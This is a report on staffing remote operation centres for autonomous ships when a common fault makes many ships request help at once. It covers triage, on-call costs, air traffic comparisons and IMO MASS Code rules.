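Ships with the same software may make the same error in estimating how much time they have left. Suppose D, E, F and G all report twice the time they have, because their shared program underestimates how fast a current will carry them. They report 10, 30, 90 and 100 minutes. The order by deadline is unchanged, but the overload is hidden because there now appears to be time to help all four, so the software doesn't warn that a choice is needed. The operator works through them in deadline order and only D gets help in time, which puts the ferry at risk.

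False satellite positions can also change the order. A ship drifting towards a shoal may report that the nearest danger is hours away, and software that relies on the report will put it last. A fault could also make every ship report the same extreme urgency. The software then could not rank them by urgency and might use something irrelevant instead, such as the order in which the messages arrived.

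A centre can guard against this by making its own estimate of each ship's time left, using charts, weather forecasts, the ship's last reliable position and information from coastal traffic services. It should rank ships by the shorter of its own estimate and the ship's until someone finds out which is right. However, pessimistic estimates make the queue look more overloaded than it is, so the software may set aside a ship that an operator could have reached.

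The supervisor can also use the first cases to check the times ships report. If the first two ships turn out to have only half the time they reported, the supervisor can halve the figure for every ship running the same software and rank the queue again.

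## Staffing for the peak

Triage changes which ships wait, but it doesn't add operator time. In the 18-ship burst with 60-minute holding times, five operators reach three ships too late, whatever order they work in. To reach every ship in time, the centre needs either extra people who arrive soon enough or a smaller burst.

### How soon extra help has to arrive

Suppose an extra operator opens a first request d minutes after the burst begins. This delay includes noticing the surge, reaching the person, any journey, and logging in. For holding time H, takeover time t (five minutes in the example) and handling time s (20 minutes):

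**Ships one extra operator helps in time = ⌊(H − t − d) / s⌋ + 1**

If d + t is longer than H, the answer is zero. The delays in the table are illustrative.

| Source of help | Delay | Holding time 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve operator in the control room | None | 6 ships | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qualified office staff in the building | 10 minutes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
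| Operator at a partner centre | 15 minutes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator on call at home | 45 minutes | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crew or pilot sent by boat | 3 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator on call at home is therefore nearly as useful as one in the building if ships can wait two hours, but no help if they can wait only 30 minutes. A centre has to know how long its ships can wait before it can count on-call operators as a reserve.

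### People already in the building

A reserve operator needs work that can stop at once, such as training or checking routine voyage plans. An operator who is steering a ship into port is not in reserve, even if listed that way on the rota. It is less of a problem if the reserve operator is covering a colleague's break, because the colleague is usually close by and can be back within ten minutes. That is soon enough if the ship's holding time is 60 minutes, but too late if it is only ten.

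Qualifications and office hours limit how far a company can use its office staff as a reserve, even though it already pays them. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should be qualified at least to the level of STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, and should have extra training in remote operations. A former ship's officer who now plans voyages could keep up those qualifications, but a clerk would need more than a short course. Office hours cover only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if surges come at random times, about three-quarters of them will come when the office is empty.

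Unqualified staff can still shorten the queue by phoning coastal authorities, ordering tugs and keeping the log. If this cut each request from 20 minutes to 18, the last three ships in the example would get effective help after 59 minutes, just within the 60-minute limit. At 15 minutes per request, they would get it after 50 minutes. Two or three assistants could do as much as an additional operator if paperwork and phone calls take up that much of each request, which a centre could check by timing them.

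### What an on-call team saves

The cost of covering the 18-ship burst depends heavily on the holding time. The comparison below uses these assumptions:

- Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 5.7 employees, as in the MUNIN cost study.
- Each employee costs $100,000 a year, or about $65 per hour on duty.
- People on call receive 20% of normal pay while they wait and four hours' full pay when called in.
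- They open their first request 45 minutes after the burst begins.
- Bursts come every 50 days, or about seven times a year.

Eighteen operators on permanent duty would require 103 employees and cost about $10.3 million a year, compared with $2.85 million for five operators. Keeping three more people on call would add $342,000, and calling them in would add less than $6,000.

| | 18 on duty | 6 on duty | 5 on duty, 3 on call |
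|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $10.3 million | $3.4 million | $3.2 million |
| Cost per ship | $342,000 | $114,000 | $107,000 |
| Ships helped too late: 60-minute holding time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45-minute holding time | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 30-minute holding time | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 10-minute holding time | 0 | 12 | 13 |

The on-call team costs less than a third as much as permanent cover for every request. But it is only slightly cheaper than putting a sixth operator on duty, because that operator can help three ships within an hour and each person on call can help only one. If on-call pay were a third of normal pay instead of 20%, that small saving would disappear.

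The sixth operator is also the safer choice. If a gale shortened the holding time from 60 minutes to 45, six operators would still reach every ship in time, while on-call staff would reach none. For ships that can wait two hours, on-call staff are much better value, since each costs a fifth as much as a permanent operator and can help four ships, compared with six for the permanent operator. The calculation leaves out workstations. The three options need 18, six and eight of them, respectively.

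An on-call plan also needs a clear trigger. With a 45-minute delay and a five-minute takeover, a supervisor has only ten minutes of the 60-minute holding time to decide whether to call people in. The centre could call them in automatically whenever six ships need help at the same time. If requests were independent, this would happen about once every two years in the example, so false alarms would be rare.

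Staff on call at home can't cover every duty. *MGN 703* (2024), the guidance for small uncrewed workboats from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, requires the master to be physically present at a remote operations centre and readily available to take control. Fatigue also limits the use of on-call staff. An operator called in at 3 am may not be fit to start a normal shift at 7 am, so a night surge can leave the centre short of people the next day.

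### Borrowing operators from another centre

Two centres that serve different seas and use different software are unlikely to have a surge on the same day, so they could cover for each other cheaply. The MASS Code allows this but makes it slow to arrange.

Under paragraph 5.3.1, a centre should hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Surveyors issue it after testing that the centre and the ship work together. The ship's own record lists the centres approved for it, and changing that list may require another survey. For two centres with 30 ships each to be able to take over any of each other's ships, they would need 60 certificates in addition to the 60 they already have. They would have to obtain the extra certificates before a surge, because surveyors cannot test a ship and a centre while requests are queuing.

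Moving people instead of ships avoids the extra certificates, but the rules on familiarisation still apply. IMO asks that operators be "fully familiar" with the ship and the centre before they take responsibility for a watch. Operators assigned to a ship should also learn its equipment, procedures and characteristics. The Code doesn't specify how long this takes. If each operator needed one day per ship, preparing 29 operators for another fleet of 30 ships would take 870 working days, though much less if many of the ships were identical.

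A visiting operator who deals with a single request may not be taking over a watch if they only answer a question about a camera image. That is much harder to argue if they steer the ship, and an unfamiliar ship is most dangerous when it already has a problem. The rule is sensible, but it means a centre can borrow only people it has trained beforehand.

Sharing staff would be easier if a separate management company ran several centres under one safety system, as the Code allows. The company could hold certificates for many owners' ships and train a common reserve, but it would still have to check that its centres don't all depend on the same software supplier or satellite network.

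### Sending people to the ship

Crews and pilots can do things that nobody ashore can, such as restarting an engine or freeing a jammed anchor, but they almost never arrive within the holding time of a coastal ship in trouble. Eighteen ships would also need 18 teams, and rough seas that cause a surge can prevent boarding by boat.

The master is also legally required to be aboard whenever anyone else is. Read literally, this rule would prevent two engineers from boarding a drifting ship without someone qualified to take command, and would require a master on the ship even when a pilot arrives. The new master would need time to become familiar with the ship before taking over.

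A boarding party is more useful later in a surge, because it can relieve an operator who would otherwise steer the same ship for hours. Each crew that takes over a ship frees one operator. This works only if the original holding time is long or an operator keeps the ship safe until the boat arrives.

### Making the burst smaller

The centre can also use its number of operators to limit how many ships it exposes to one cause. Five operators can help 15 ships in time if the holding time is 60 minutes, but only five ships if it is ten minutes. In a busy strait with ten-minute holding times, the company should have at most five ships at once, and fewer if it wants an operator free for the rest of its 30 ships.

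Suppose eight ships reach the strait together and three wait outside for six hours. If a ship costs $20,000 a day, the delay costs $15,000. Three more operators on permanent duty would cost $1.71 million a year, so waiting is cheaper unless it happens more than about 114 times a year. But the company knows the ships' routes in advance, so it could bring in three extra operators just for the passage, for about $1,200 at normal pay. Holding ships back makes most sense when no extra operators are available, and only if the ships have a safe place to wait.

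The same is true of storms. If a gale halves the holding time to 30 minutes, the example centre needs nine operators instead of five. Four extra people for 24 hours cost about $6,200, whereas four permanent posts cost $2.28 million a year. A forecast gives on-call staff time to reach their desks before the first request arrives. The centre still needs nine working desks, and the extra operators must already know the ships.

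The company can't forecast a software fault, but it can choose when to install an update. It could update the 30 ships in six groups of five, two days apart, while the ships are in port or in open water and extra operators are on duty. A fault that appears within two days then affects only five ships. Staggering doesn't help with a fault that appears only after every ship has the update, such as an error triggered by a date. The last group also gets the update ten days after the first, which is a long time to leave a known security hole open.

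Running different software on different ships gives more lasting protection. If half the fleet used a second supplier's navigation system, a fault in either system would affect at most 15 ships. If 60% of those requested help, the burst would be nine ships instead of 18, and five operators could help all nine within 30 minutes. However, each system would have its own faults, so bursts might come twice as often, and operators would have to know both systems. The systems might also share map data or a satellite receiver, in which case the fleet would be less protected than it seemed.

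The MASS Code adds to the cost of both measures. Updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require an additional survey, and a second system means more updates to check. The survey requirement is reasonable for safety, but it gives owners a reason to run one version everywhere and update the whole fleet at once. Administrations could reduce the problem by approving a staggered update plan as a whole.

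### How air traffic services limit peaks

For decades, air traffic control has limited peaks in demand by delaying flights before take-off. In Europe, Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation, compares planned flights with the number that controllers say they can handle in each block of airspace. If too many would arrive in the same hour, it gives some of them later take-off times. The US Federal Aviation Administration does much the same when bad weather reduces the number of aircraft an airport can accept.

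Flow management makes aircraft wait on the ground, where they can wait safely for hours, because an aircraft in the air has limited fuel. A shipping company would similarly hold ships in port or in open water before they enter waters where they can wait only briefly. Flow management also helps after a sudden failure. When a fault in Britain's flight-planning system forced staff to enter plans by hand on 28 August 2023, the air traffic company NATS restricted traffic, and airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. The restriction kept new flights away while controllers dealt with those already in the air.

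A centre for autonomous ships could adopt the same rule and stop departures as soon as a surge begins. It would have less control over traffic than an air traffic service, because it controls only its own ships and a strait may be full of other vessels. Stopping departures would mainly keep the surge from growing, and would not help the 18 ships that have already requested assistance.

Air traffic controllers also change how they divide their work, often combining several blocks of airspace at one desk on a quiet night and splitting them between desks when traffic rises. European projects have tested the same idea with whole airports, using remote towers where controllers watch distant runways through cameras. In these tests, one controller looks after two or three small airports and passes one to a colleague when traffic builds. Jung and colleagues include a remote-tower project, DTT, in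 their review of how centres for ships might be organised.

Splitting works because small airports have timetables, so a supervisor can predict the busy hour and hand over an airport before it starts. It also needs a second controller who is free and holds the right local approval, just as a ship centre needs a second operator who knows the ship. If three airports become busy together, the centre needs three controllers. Splitting moves spare people to busy desks, but in a common-cause event every desk may need to split at once.

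### What the MASS Code asks of a centre

Every conventional ship has a minimum safe manning document, which states the smallest crew it may sail with. IMO extends the idea to remote operations. Under section 5.9, a centre should have a separate manning document for each ship it operates. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, approved by every flag state that issued one of those documents.

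The master plan is the natural place to deal with a surge. Thirty manning documents may each require one navigator to be available in an emergency, and the same navigator could satisfy all 30. Only the plan shows how many times the centre has counted that person. But if the ships fly five flags, five administrations approve the plan, and the Code doesn't require any of them to check peak demand across the whole centre.

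Paragraph 5.9.6 gives them grounds to do so, since manning decisions under it should consider normal operation, degraded states, fallback states and emergencies. Its wording would allow a strict administration to ask how many ships one event might put into a fallback state at once, and whether the smallest shift could reach them in time. It would also allow a lenient one to look at a single ship's emergency, find that an operator is available, and approve the document.

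Under paragraph 6.4.2, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the approval, and the risk assessment for whatever has changed should then be repeated. The effect on waiting times is easy to miss if each new ship looks like a small change. Going from 29 ships to 30 changes little, but growing from five to 30 one ship at a time makes the largest burst of requests six times as large if the same share of the fleet is exposed.

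Paragraph 13.4.3 may affect staffing more than any other rule. It says that dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control when an emergency alarm goes off and keep it until the emergency is over. This is plainly right for one ship, but if three of the 18 ships in the burst have emergencies, three of the five operators can no longer help anyone else, assuming "dedicated" has its natural meaning. With a 60-minute holding time, the other two can help six of the remaining 15 ships in time, so nine get help too late instead of three.

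The number of available masters is an even tighter limit. The Code allows only one master per ship at a time, but sets no limit on how many ships one person may command. MUNIN's single captain for 30 ships could not be dedicated to three emergencies at once. The company could transfer command of two ships to deputies, but under the Code a new master should first have enough time to understand the situation and be fully familiar with the ship. To follow this provision, a centre needs several people qualified as master on the same shift, already trained on the same ships.

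Not every shared fault calls for dedicated operators. The Code follows IMO's existing standard for bridge alerts, which ranks an emergency alarm above an ordinary alarm. A problem that affects several ships counts as an ordinary alarm, so requests from 12 ships about satellite interference need prompt attention but not 12 dedicated operators.

The Code's chapter on safety management comes closest to calling for a reserve. Under it, a company preparing contingency plans should consider standby arrangements, prompt mobilisation of people and equipment at the ship and the centre, and suspending operations if necessary. These are the right subjects, but the chapter calls for plans that keep "the MASS" safe, in the singular, and leaves the company to decide how large the standby team should be.

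### Limits and tests

The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator and doesn't call for a test in which several ships ask for help at once. Its verification plan should cover faults, fallback states and unexpected inputs, including their timing. Operators should take part in realistic trials before certification, and the documents should make it possible to evaluate their expected workload. A centre could meet all of these provisions by testing one ship at a time. Thirty successful surveys, each with a free operator, would not show how the centre would perform when 18 ships ask for help at once.

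Britain's MCA guidance similarly makes the owner responsible for having enough operators for all conditions, including emergencies, and for avoiding excessive workloads, but gives no ratio in its manning provisions. It usefully adds that a vessel should enter a safe state if its minimum manning can't be met, and stay there until it can. During a surge this could apply to many vessels, so the safe state has to last as long as the staff shortage.

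Individual approvals can be stricter than the general rules. Massterly's approval, for example, limited each operator to two ships before its three-ship trial. Classification societies also have their own rules for remote operation, so an owner would need to check those of the society that classes the ship.

A fixed ratio is open to reasonable objections, because ten ships in mid-ocean may be less work than two in a strait, and a legal maximum of six could easily become the normal number everywhere. Liam Talbot of the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology defends setting goals instead of prescribing technical solutions in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (October 2026). He asks what evidence would show that fallback behaviour stays safe when conditions such as bad weather push a ship past its limits, and thinks industry and regulators should work out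 the answer. He also warns that examining each component separately risks missing the interfaces between them, as happens when surveyors test a centre with one ship at a time.

A test would avoid the weaknesses of a ratio. The surveyor could set the largest credible number of simultaneous requests, have that many simulated ships ask for help, and check that each gets effective help within its holding time. The certificate's record already has a section for the centre's operational limitations, such as the number of control stations. That section could include the test result, for example "no more than 15 simultaneous requests with 60-minute holding times and five operators".

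IMO has already recognised a similar problem on individual ships. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a summary of the May meeting, IMO is preparing standards to stop alarms from overwhelming engine-room staff in critical situations and plans to finish them by 2028.

### A staffing model for remote centres

Companies already have software for working out how many people a ship needs. *Next Generation Maritime Workforce Planning* (Rizvanolli and John, 2025) describes how the German research institute Fraunhofer CML is adapting one such tool, SCEDAS, to remote operations. The tool breaks a voyage into tasks, such as keeping watch, mooring and maintenance, each with a time and a list of people qualified to do it. It then assigns the tasks to people without breaking the rules on hours of rest, and counts how many people the schedule requires.

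The worked example is a 100-metre container ship on short sea routes with a crew of 11. Moving all navigational watches ashore requires three officers at the centre but removes only two of the four deck officers on board, because the master and second officer still have duties such as overseeing pilot boarding. The total rises from 11 people to 12. Any saving therefore has to come from sharing shore staff between ships, which also creates the risk of a queue.

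Rizvanolli and John note that a centre handling two ships at different stages of a voyage would have substantially more work if both reached port together. They add that a crew is always on board and can take on an unexpected task at little extra cost, whereas shore staff work planned shifts and are less flexible at short notice. They conclude that a centre will reach its full potential only if it keeps staffing needs low at peak times, and they call for a minimum manning standard for centres.

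The published case doesn't represent correlated demand. It schedules known tasks for one ship and leaves the scheduling of several ships for future work. A schedule for several ships would capture two arrivals planned for the same hour, but not a fault that makes 18 ships call without warning. The charts also use half-hour blocks, which are too coarse for a ship that can wait only ten minutes.

The tool could still be useful for planning for a surge. A planner could add 18 urgent tasks at 3 am on a quiet night, give each a deadline, and see which ones the people on duty could finish in time. Repeating this for different hours would show when the rota is weakest. The ship's schedule took less than ten seconds to calculate on an ordinary laptop, so running many cases should be practical, although a 30-ship fleet would take longer. The planner would have to supply the size of the burst, because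 a list of routine tasks doesn't include it.

### The timetable to binding rules

IMO plans to learn from the voluntary Code before making it binding. In May 2026, governments agreed to an "experience-building phase" in which they will collect information on how the Code works, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The working group ran out of time to draft a framework for this phase, so the task passed to the committee's next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *Circular Letter No.5240*, 2026).

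MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives 2028 for drafting the mandatory code, 1 July 2030 as the latest date for adopting it, and 1 January 2032 for its entry into force. Several delegations called the last two dates unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target. DNV adds that governments may adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete, so late evidence may not affect the first version.

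That is a particular problem for surges, because small fleets may go years without one. The second stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, for example, uses only four vessels and two centres.

The December session is due to design the reporting form, including its data fields. Some delegations want to avoid an excessive burden, but three figures would take little effort to report: the most ships that needed help at once, the longest wait for an operator, and the number of qualified operators on duty at the time. Centres could report the same figures from simulator exercises with many ships, which would provide evidence about large bursts of requests years before a large fleet has one at sea.
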